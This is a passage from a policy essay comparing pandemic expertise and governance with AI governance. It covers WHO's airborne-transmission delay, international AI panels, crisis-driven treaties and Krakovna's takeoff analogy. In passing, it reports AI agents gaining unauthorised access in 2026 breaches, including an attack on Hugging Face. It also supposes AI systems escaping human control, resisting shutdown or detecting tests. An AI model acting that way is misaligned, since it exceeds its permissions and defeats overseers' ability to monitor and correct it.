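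Evidence for aerosols was already accumulating. On 10 March, 61 people attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State, including one with symptoms. The county's public health department later counted 52 confirmed or probable cases among the other 60. In a restaurant in Guangzhou, the virus had spread between families at neighbouring tables. Neither case ruled out every other route, but large droplets were a poor explanation for so many infections in one evening.

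In July 2020 the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists. WHO then accepted that airborne spread was possible but still considered it unlikely. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace how WHO's position changed after that. WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why. On 30 April 2021, 13 months after denying that the virus was airborne, it stated that aerosols were important but avoided the word "airborne". It did not use that word plainly on a web page until December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier.

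Jimenez and colleagues blame an old error about how respiratory infections spread. For centuries people had believed that bad air caused disease. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin helped to replace that belief with the view that respiratory infections spread almost entirely by contact and droplets. His successors saw that people usually caught these infections at close range and took this as proof that droplets spread them. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out, so infection at close range is not evidence for droplets over aerosols.

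WHO's guidance also put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), when the correct figure is about 100. The guidance therefore treated many particles that people can inhale as if they fell straight to the floor.

WHO also required much stronger proof of aerosols than of droplets. According to Jimenez and colleagues, it commissioned a review of airborne spread from a team with no aerosol scientists. The reviewers considered only whether anyone had found live virus in the air, a test that researchers had never met for measles or tuberculosis, though both are accepted as airborne. Nobody published a comparable review of the evidence for droplets.

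Jimenez and colleagues, who include Morawska, are on one side of this dispute. Their account of the scientific error is convincing because readers can check the physics and the dates. Their suggestions about motives, such as avoiding the expense of better masks and saving face, are plausible but harder to prove. They also believe the delay made the pandemic harder to control, but do not estimate by how much. WHO had some reason for caution in March 2020, when the evidence was indirect and hospitals were short of high-grade masks, but this justified only admitting uncertainty and did not justify calling the other view misinformation. Opening windows costs so little that, by the cost-loss rule, WHO could have recommended it long before the proof was complete.

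WHO's advisers knew a great deal about preventing infection in hospitals, but how far a particle travels through a room is a question for physicists and engineers. A committee therefore needs people from every discipline the answer depends on, including people its organisers do not usually meet. Outsiders are not generally reliable, however. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrongly predicted in July 2020 that the American epidemic would be over within four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 deaths. The aerosol scientists deserved a hearing because they had studied the mechanism in dispute and could name evidence that would distinguish the theories.

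### Two international panels on AI

Governments have tried to avoid depending on a single group of AI experts by setting up international panels. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of its advisory panel. The writers have the final say over its content. They published an interim version in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter updates in between.

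The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members from a list proposed by the Secretary-General, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the first is due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

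In Birch's terms, both panels give normatively light advice. Bengio's group describes disagreement more openly than SAGE's minutes did. The 2025 edition of its report said that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. But it did not count how many experts held each view, so a minister could not tell whether a view was held by a small minority or by half the field.

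Both panels mainly review evidence that others produce, much of it from the companies. The think tank Chatham House points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. It wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models, into trusted technical authorities with a formal role in emergencies. Agreements with leading developers already give the institutes access that other public bodies lack.

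They would need lasting funding to do this well. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling infectious disease, had a budget of £287 million in the year before the pandemic, but the government later allocated £37 billion to a hastily built testing and tracing service. Bartos, who worked on the Independent Panel's report, describes how governments with underfunded health agencies turned to commercial data firms for help. Similarly, a government without its own AI specialists might have to ask the company that caused an emergency to explain it.

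### When experts work for the companies they warn about

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for its developers or own shares in them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed.

Critics see such warnings as advertising. An executive who calls a product dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful, and may hope for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Talk of extinction can also distract politicians from harm that is already happening.

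Others take the warnings more seriously because of who makes them. Employees see new models before anyone else does, and alarming the public invites regulation and may frighten customers. Some people who give similar warnings have little to gain from them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to punish people who raise concerns.

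How much a warning should change a minister's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a minister starts with a 10 per cent belief in some danger, and an executive would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should raise the minister's belief only to about 13 per cent. If an employee who risks losing a job would speak up 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 5 per cent if it were not, the same minister should move to about 53 per cent. (All these figures are only illustrations.)

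A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is better evidence than one that may help sales, though a sincere employee can still be mistaken. Reassurance should be judged the same way. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk, led AI research at Meta for years and then founded a company that is pursuing a different kind of AI. His interests are at least as strong as those of the people he criticises, though that does not make him wrong. Where possible, governments should ask both sides for test results that others can repeat, because such results can be checked whatever the motives of the people who produced them.

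### Who has predicted well

Past forecasts are another guide to reliability. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and about 2,000 members of the public how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 that year. Each gave a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer. The true figure fell within the range for 44 per cent of the experts and 12 per cent of the public. The experts did much better than the public but were still far too confident.

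AI experts have made a similar mistake about how fast the technology would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions from the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates differed so widely. These are the average probabilities that participants gave to results AI systems went on to achieve by mid-2025:

| Result | AI experts | People with strong forecasting records |
|---|---|---|
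| Score on competition mathematics problems | 21% | 9% |
| Score on a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7% |
| Score on questions about long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the proven forecasters were further off. In 2026, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that recent results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

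The most alarmed experts can still be wrong. Four test scores are a small sample, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on such short-term questions and beliefs about extinction. Experts have also expected AI to change ordinary work sooner than it did. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

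Forecasts of more distant events still differ widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported that experts' median date for AI better than top professionals in nearly all non-physical occupations was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system, under a different definition, in October 2032. Governments should therefore give experts' measurements of current models more weight than their predicted dates for future ones, and prepare for progress faster than the median forecast.

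### How much trust health agencies have lost

Good advice achieves little if people do not believe it. American surveys show that trust fell after 2020, but the size of the fall depends on whom the question is about:

| Americans who trust | 2020 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists to act in the public interest, at least a fair amount (Pew) | 87% in April | 73% in October 2023, 77% in October 2025 |
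| The CDC for reliable information, at least a fair amount (KFF) | 83% in April, on the coronavirus | 50% in September 2025, on vaccines |
| Doctors and hospitals, a lot (Perlis and colleagues) | 72% in April | 40% in January 2024 |

KFF asked about different subjects in the two years, so the fall of 33 points is only a rough measure. Much of the recent loss was among Democrats, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary and replaced the government's vaccine advisers, so mistakes during the pandemic cannot explain all of it. April 2020 is also a high starting point, because people often rally behind institutions at the beginning of a crisis. But Pew found that 86 per cent of respondents trusted scientists in January 2019, before the pandemic, so scientists' loss of about 9 points is not just the end of a temporary rise.

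In a study published in 2025, Cologna and colleagues surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The decline is therefore not a worldwide collapse of trust in science.

### Ways to make advice more trustworthy

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that future SAGE minutes state how confident the group is and explain the main uncertainties. It also recommends an open register of experts, and early publication of scientific, economic and social advice together with the minutes of expert groups. In experiments published in 2020, Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, although officials sometimes fear that admitting doubt will lose them the public's trust. A health agency that announces a range also has less to retract later than one that has called its critics'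 view misinformation.

Advisory groups could go further and publish dissent, as many courts do. The majority would give its view, and members who disagreed would sign a short explanation and name the evidence that would change their minds. Ministers would still get the central view that Van-Tam wanted, but they would also see what might be wrong with it. Politicians could misuse a dissent to justify what they already wanted to do, but they can already do that by finding a friendly expert outside the committee, as Johnson's challenge meeting showed. Bengio's group could similarly report how many of its experts hold each position.

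None of this determines what a government ought to do. A government can keep that question separate by giving it to a different body. The German Ethics Council, whose members parliament and the government propose in equal numbers, published advice on 27 March 2020 on the conflict between protecting hospitals and restricting freedom. It insisted that politicians had to make the final decisions. A separate council makes value judgements visible, but ethicists, like epidemiologists, are not elected.

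Citizens' assemblies address that objection by choosing ordinary people at random, giving them time with experts and asking for their conclusions. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the law on abortion in April 2017, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum a year later. Belgium held a panel of 60 randomly selected people on AI in 2024. The Irish assembly took about five months over abortion, which is too long when infections are doubling every few days. But before the next pandemic, an assembly could consider how much schooling a country should give up to keep its hospitals working. Ministers could then ask SAGE which measures would stay within that limit.

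## Whether a crisis produces lasting rules

Ministers have little time to consult anyone once a crisis begins, but a crisis may make them accept rules they have refused for years. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. Chatham House published their paper in March 2026, before that year's breaches by AI agents.

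They see little chance of such rules in normal times. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no reason to accept limits by treaty. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights, and many other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. A disaster could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, governments adopted binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

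Wilkinson and colleagues think four factors determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- **Framing:** whether people see the event as a shared international threat or an isolated failure.
- **Legitimate authority:** whether somebody whom others accept can make decisions quickly.
- **Existing pathways:** whether laws, forums and emergency procedures are already in place.
- **Aligned incentives:** whether the main countries and companies still want the rules after the shock has passed.

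### The financial crisis and WannaCry

Their example of a crisis that produced lasting rules is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in many large economies at once, which gave governments a common interest in acting. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond, and specialists understood how losses spread between banks. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system and agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had damaged their economies too.

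WannaCry led to more limited change. In May 2017 this malicious software, which locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run NHS hospitals and cost the service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to coordinate the response, and the government afterwards centralised its handling of cyber crises. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had authority over such attacks. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, two years before the attack.

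The four factors are a reasonable checklist in light of these cases, but the cases cannot show which factor matters most because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, the financial crisis had nearly all of them and COVID-19 had almost none.

### COVID-19 as the failure case

COVID-19 caused more than 7 million deaths by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments mostly acted separately, although a disaster on that scale should have led to cooperation. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, China imposed mass quarantines, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus.

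Wilkinson and colleagues find that all four factors were weak. People disagreed about where the virus came from and whom to blame, and trust in experts became partisan. WHO could not enforce its advice, and countries had already weakened the organization. Governments competed for vaccines even though they all wanted the pandemic to end. The paper concludes that COVID-19 produced "little or no durable international architecture" for similar threats.

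Three sets of rules allow a test of that conclusion:

| Rules | Adopted | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) | June 2024 | In force for most countries since September 2025 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | Not yet open for signature |
| Annex on sharing pathogens and benefits | Due in May 2026 | Unfinished, and now due in May 2027 |

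The paper's verdict on the amendments to the International Health Regulations is too harsh. The amendments are binding and created a new level of alert, the pandemic emergency, but the paper's case study leaves them out. They also support the paper's argument about existing pathways, because governments found it easier to amend old regulations than to complete a new treaty.

The size of a disaster evidently does not determine how much governments will agree on afterwards. Governments asked WHO to revise the International Health Regulations in 1995, but the work went slowly until SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. They adopted the new version in May 2005, and it helped that they had begun the revision before SARS. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people, but more than six years after the alarm, the main treaty it prompted still has no legal force.

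### Why a country would share a dangerous virus

The missing annex would create a system for Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries would rapidly share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from what is shared.

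The Pandemic Agreement already contains part of the bargain. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports that in a pandemic emergency each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its production. It would donate at least half of that share, or 10 per cent of production, and reserve the rest at affordable prices. Out of a billion vaccine doses, WHO would get about 200 million, at least 100 million of them free.

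Without a bargain of this kind, a country that reports a new virus may lose by doing so. It may face travel bans, and foreign companies may use its samples to make a vaccine it cannot afford. Indonesia largely stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO in 2007, after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Scientists elsewhere then had fewer samples to check for changes in the virus. In 2011 WHO's member states agreed on a sharing system for pandemic flu, but it does not cover other viruses.

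Indonesia was still making the same argument in November 2026. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that it spoke for a group of countries that do not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. African countries proposed that samples and data stay with the countries or regions that provide them, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before getting access. Some negotiators think manufacturers will obtain genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that countries will share quickly only if they can trace what happens to their data and see what they get in return.

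The negotiators also disagree about timing. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September round for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Many governments, particularly in richer countries, want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in a remote place may pose no immediate danger to people. One delegate from a developing country said their government could not accept a duty to share unless the benefits began early in an outbreak.

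The delegate has a good case, because the 20 per cent target applies only in a pandemic emergency. It would not cover the Ebola epidemic of 2026, for which WHO has declared only the ordinary level of emergency. A country in Congo's position could have a duty to share samples without any guarantee of receiving the products companies made from them.

But contracts can slow research. Scientists published the coronavirus genome freely on 11 January 2020, and South Korea approved its first test 24 days later. Negotiating a contract with every laboratory first could have used up much of that time. If manufacturers signed standard contracts before an outbreak, countries could have a guaranteed return without this delay, which is a strong reason to finish the annex now.

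The latest talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that delegates claimed significant progress and planned three more sessions by the end of March. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Even if negotiators meet their new deadline, more than seven years will have passed since WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

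### The American withdrawal

The United States will probably not be one of the 60. According to Rebel News, the US government says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. The government has also rejected the IHR amendments. Many important vaccine manufacturers are American, and the annex has yet to define which manufacturers will take part. If American companies stayed out, WHO would receive 20 per cent of a much smaller total.

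Other countries have kept working on the agreement since the US withdrawal. In autumn 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics that welcomed the agreement and called on negotiators to finish the annex. An AI treaty would be harder to sustain without the United States, because most of the leading developers would be outside it.

### What governments could prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before a crisis, so that they do not have to start from nothing during one. Countries would agree on each draft's scope, main duties and wording, and on which risks are unacceptable. The draft would have separate parts, so governments could adopt only those that suited the crisis. They could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who bears the costs, until they were ready to bring the treaty into force.

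The last part of this advice looks doubtful after the Pandemic Agreement. Its negotiators postponed the most contentious question to an annex, which has held up the whole agreement ever since. A new pandemic might force a compromise, but countries would be bargaining over vaccines while people were dying. Governments drafting an AI treaty should therefore try to settle early what a country gets in return for reporting a dangerous incident.

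Governments would give public AI institutes a formal role in a crisis. An institute that already tests models could start work at once, while a new agency would first have to hire people. Governments would also define in advance what triggers emergency powers, which might include demanding data from companies or temporarily restricting a system. Courts and the public would need to be able to check how officials used those powers.

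Finally, the paper recommends permanent contacts between countries' technical experts and private channels between political leaders, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Experts can keep talking when diplomats cannot, and these contacts cost little. Their value depends on whether governments let the experts pass on bad news.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 produced

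The United States and China took up part of this advice within months. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to regular talks on the technology, which were due to take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

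Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and American officials have since described the two countries' aims in similar terms, but it is less clear that the breaches by AI agents led to the agreement. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* presents the breaches as examples of what the channel might be for. The July attack on Hugging Face may have made the matter more urgent, but the Medicare breach became public only the day before the announcement, too late to have prompted it.

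At the end of September, the channel had no starting date, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, and the governments had not said which incidents it would cover or what they would share. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the two sides as setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

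The experts VOA interviewed had different ideas about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested issuing one whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. Several of the 2026 breaches would meet Triolo's threshold if they happened in one of the two countries, but they probably wouldn't meet Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it would know when to warn the other.

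Competition continued while the officials talked. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, Global Times reports. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cites Bessent as saying the two leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go beyond the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But neither country can easily check what the other's armed forces do.

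A wider agreement looks less likely. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reports that he accepted AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling, but called it almost entirely good. China's foreign ministry said the country wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

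The UN process has so far given governments places to discuss AI but no binding rules. Alongside its scientific panel, the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken what its members agree on.

The incidents of 2026 were therefore not the kind of crisis the paper describes. They led to pauses by companies, a review in Australia and perhaps some of the urgency behind the US-China channel, but the White House accord was voluntary. Nobody is known to have died, and the damage was too small and uneven to give the major powers a common interest in a treaty. This fits the paper's argument but is weak evidence for it, because only about four months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Even after SARS, governments took about two years to agree on new health regulations.

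### If the first disaster is irreversible

Even if rules tend to follow disasters, politicians would be reckless to wait for one when a technology's first disaster might be permanent, as with a mirror bacterium spreading in the wild or an AI system that nobody could shut down. If, for illustration, one in ten of the crises large enough to change governments' minds were irreversible, a plan that depended on having a crisis first would fail completely one time in ten, however good the draft treaties were.

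Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they recommend preparing for a crisis, not waiting for one. They say crises are not desirable, call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before a crisis. They also warn that governments that wait without preparing will probably end up with badly designed rules.

The reply answers the charge that they want governments to do nothing, but it does not solve the problem of irreversible harm, because a treaty that governments adopt after a disaster cannot prevent that disaster. Some of their other proposals could prevent one, including ways to shut down a dangerous system, outside monitoring of how AI systems behave, and emergency powers with agreed triggers. Governments worried about permanent harm should put those first.

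They should also keep trying to reach agreements before anything goes wrong. One of the paper's examples gives some reason for hope. In 2016, countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. No sudden disaster forced them to. American officials had drafted an amendment years earlier, so a text was ready when governments' interests changed. An AI treaty would be much harder to agree on, because the gases had substitutes and the Montreal Protocol already provided a forum.

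## How far pandemic lessons carry over to AI

Researchers who plan for AI emergencies have borrowed many of their ideas from public health, and those ideas will work only as far as the two problems are alike. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, compared COVID-19 with a gradual arrival of advanced AI. Krakovna called the post "fairly speculative".

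"Takeoff" here means the period in which AI transforms the world. Krakovna used the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At a more familiar 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

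### Krakovna's three expectations

A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the world had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and that most institutions wasted them.

Krakovna argued that health officials failed to adapt what they had learned from epidemics such as SARS to COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. She thought general AI might differ from earlier AI in ways that made old safeguards just as hard to adapt. Her criticism of health officials fits Europe and North America better than Taiwan or South Korea, where officials did use what they had learned. She also described COVID-19 as more virulent than earlier diseases, but SARS killed a much larger share of its patients.

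Western countries had at least a month's warning to buy protective equipment and expand testing, but most did neither. Krakovna considered this a bad sign for AI, because the danger of a pandemic was widely known and the precautions were cheap, while the danger from general AI is less tangible. As late as March 2020, many people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before people agreed on the danger, and risked looking panicked. She expected the same with AI, because sceptics could keep dismissing each advance as not real AI.

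She concluded that, unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

### The replies

A commenter named Matthew thought the analogy misleading. He saw the pandemic as closer to a fast takeoff, because the virus had been irrelevant and then appeared suddenly. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would be doing much of the economy's work before the most dramatic changes, so people would notice it as easily as they notice cars. He thought COVID-19 was harder to notice because it took months of data to show that it was worse than seasonal flu, and because it mainly affected old people, whose deaths others took less seriously.

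Krakovna conceded part of this, writing that the response in early 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 a better guide to a slow one. But she doubted that seeing AI everywhere would make people worry about more powerful versions. She expected that if every home had a robot, some people would point out that theirs was not trying to take over the world.

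Events up to late 2026 favour Krakovna on this point. Matthew was right that people would notice AI, but noticing it did not make them agree about the danger. The head of Anthropic was calling for a slower pace, while President Trump opposed global rules and called the technology almost entirely good.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave different objections in the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020. He thought COVID-19 had caused many new problems, whereas the underlying reasons AI systems misbehave would stay much the same as the systems improved. He also expected people to have more time to make decisions about AI, and pointed out that they could prevent a dangerous system from ever arising, which is rarely possible with a pandemic.

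Another commenter challenged Shah's claim about new problems by listing pandemic failures that involved nothing new, such as regulators obstructing testing, and Shah accepted that these counted against it. His point about time is also doubtful. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, and he expected to have years for AI, but he admitted that people might not hurry without an obvious crisis. OpenAI staff noticed models on the open internet more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not use that time. This was only one incident, but it shows that a company can fail to act on a warning about its own product.

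The case for prevention is much stronger for AI than for natural pandemics, because a company can decide not to build or release a model, while nobody has that choice about a natural virus.

After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna added more examples to her post. The British government had delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and the UK banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that small AI disasters would make institutions better at handling similar ones. She also complained that nobody had treated a possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 as a reason to restrict gain-of-function research. That complaint is now out of date because of the American rules of 2024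 to 2026.

### What other researchers concluded in April 2020

In *COVID-19 & Catastrophic Risk*, Gronlund (2020) asked specialists in several fields what the pandemic implied for other dangers. She did so for the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued, in Gronlund's *Toby Ord* (2020), that the problem was a failure to listen to predictions already made. He wanted governments to study near misses, because people learn little from a catastrophe once memories fade and even less from one that has never happened. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared preparation to carrying a spare tyre. The comparison makes preparing for AI disasters look too easy, because drivers know roughly how often tyres go flat and a spare works whatever caused the puncture. Governments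 have no comparable estimate for AI disasters and no single remedy.

In an interview in Gronlund's *Jaan Tallinn* (2020), Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, hoped that COVID-19 would be a "minimum viable catastrophe", one bad enough to make governments take larger risks seriously. So far it has not reliably made them take even pandemics seriously, since the main treaty it prompted is still not in force. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) quotes Ord as saying that people learn from an error only while they "can still feel the sting", perhaps for a couple of election cycles. Even that may have been optimistic, since the White House pandemic office had lost its whole staff a little over five years after the first lockdowns.

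Krakovna and Tallinn both helped found the institute, so their agreement is not independent support for the comparison. A better test is to examine each difference between AI and disease separately.

### Less knowledge and more kinds of threat

Akash Wasil proposed the White House pandemic office as a model for AI, but he also wrote in Georgetown Security Studies Review that scientists understand dangerous organisms much better than they understand frontier AI, and that many of the AI systems that worry them most do not exist yet.

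Not knowing how AI would cause harm weakens any lesson that relies on such knowledge. Norman and colleagues could recommend restricting travel in January 2020 because less contact slows any virus that spreads between people. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to stop using it, which would cost far more than most other precautions. But the same ignorance strengthens the case for rules that produce information, such as registration and incident reports.

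AI researchers have one advantage over epidemiologists because they can run the same model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, whereas nobody can rerun an epidemic. This advantage shrinks if a model can detect that it is being tested.

Wasil also argues that AI threats are more varied than pandemics. Every pandemic involves a biological agent, but an AI emergency might involve a terrorist using a model, a system that escapes human control or a foreign government that neglects safeguards. This variety strengthens Hallett's criticism of planning around a single scenario. It also makes general defences harder to justify. Contact tracing is useful against many infections, but a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers. In the earlier example, a defence that worked against all ten threats had an expected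 saving of twice its cost. If it worked against only three, the expected saving would be 0.6 times its cost, and it would not be worth building.

### Companies, customers and data

Wasil writes that dangerous biological research can take place only in verified facilities, while frontier AI comes from technology companies that tend to move fast. That overstates how well the United States regulates privately funded laboratories. Still, competition between AI developers weakens the lessons from laboratory safety, because a company under pressure from rivals can relax safety levels that it wrote itself. But there are few frontier developers, so a government could put inspectors inside each one, which it could never do with every laboratory that handles microbes.

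Airlines and restaurants may oppose restrictions during an outbreak, but nobody sells the virus or depends on it for work. Alan Robock, a climate scientist, argued in Gronlund's *Alan Robock* (2020) that global warming and nuclear weapons are hard problems because powerful industries profit from leaving them unsolved. His argument also applies to AI, though he did not make that connection. Withdrawing a popular model would harm its legitimate users, which raises *C*, the cost of acting, and gives them and the developer a reason to resist. This weakens, for AI, the lesson that governments should act early and apologise later.

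Governments can also use the commercial interest to influence AI companies. A court can fine a company or hold it liable for damage, and a regulator can ask it for evidence that its model is safe.

AI companies also hold the kind of evidence health ministries collect in an outbreak, and press reports are a poor substitute for it. This strengthens the lesson that whoever sees a danger first should be legally required to report it. Such a requirement should be easier to enforce against companies than against countries, because a government can demand records from a company on its territory, while WHO cannot enter a laboratory without the country's consent. For a developer abroad, the government would have to rely on diplomacy, much as WHO does.

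### Models that a company can withdraw and models it cannot

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within hours. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The earlier rule for choosing between acting now and waiting sets the threshold at *C*/(*C* + *D*), where *D* is the extra loss from waiting. Under that rule, the two cases require very different amounts of caution.

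Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that holding back a model causes a loss of 1. If the company can watch the model closely and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, waiting might add a loss of 1, and the threshold for holding it back would be 50 per cent. If waiting means the weights become public, the added loss might be 99 and the threshold 1 per cent. The pandemic lesson about acting early therefore applies much more strongly to publishing weights, or leaving them open to theft, than to selling access to a model.

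The 50 per cent figure assumes that the company notices the trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days before OpenAI realised the agents were its own. Repairs can also be installed too late to help. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

### Synthetic biology between the two

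Synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts, resembles AI in that people develop it deliberately and expect to benefit. The Future of Life Institute's *On the Future of Computation, Synthetic Biology, and Life with George Church* (2020) mentions cures for disease and the reversal of ageing, as well as new diseases that somebody might release. If a contagious organism escaped, the result would resemble a pandemic, because the organism would spread from person to person.

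| | Natural outbreak | Synthetic biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone decide not to create the hazard? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who sees the first signs? | Doctors and health ministries | The laboratory, or doctors if it misses or hides an escape | Mostly the developer |
| How does harm spread? | By infection | By infection, if the organism is contagious | Through users, computer networks and copies of the model |
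| Can anyone recall it? | No | Not once it spreads in the wild | Yes if the developer hosts it, no if the weights are public |

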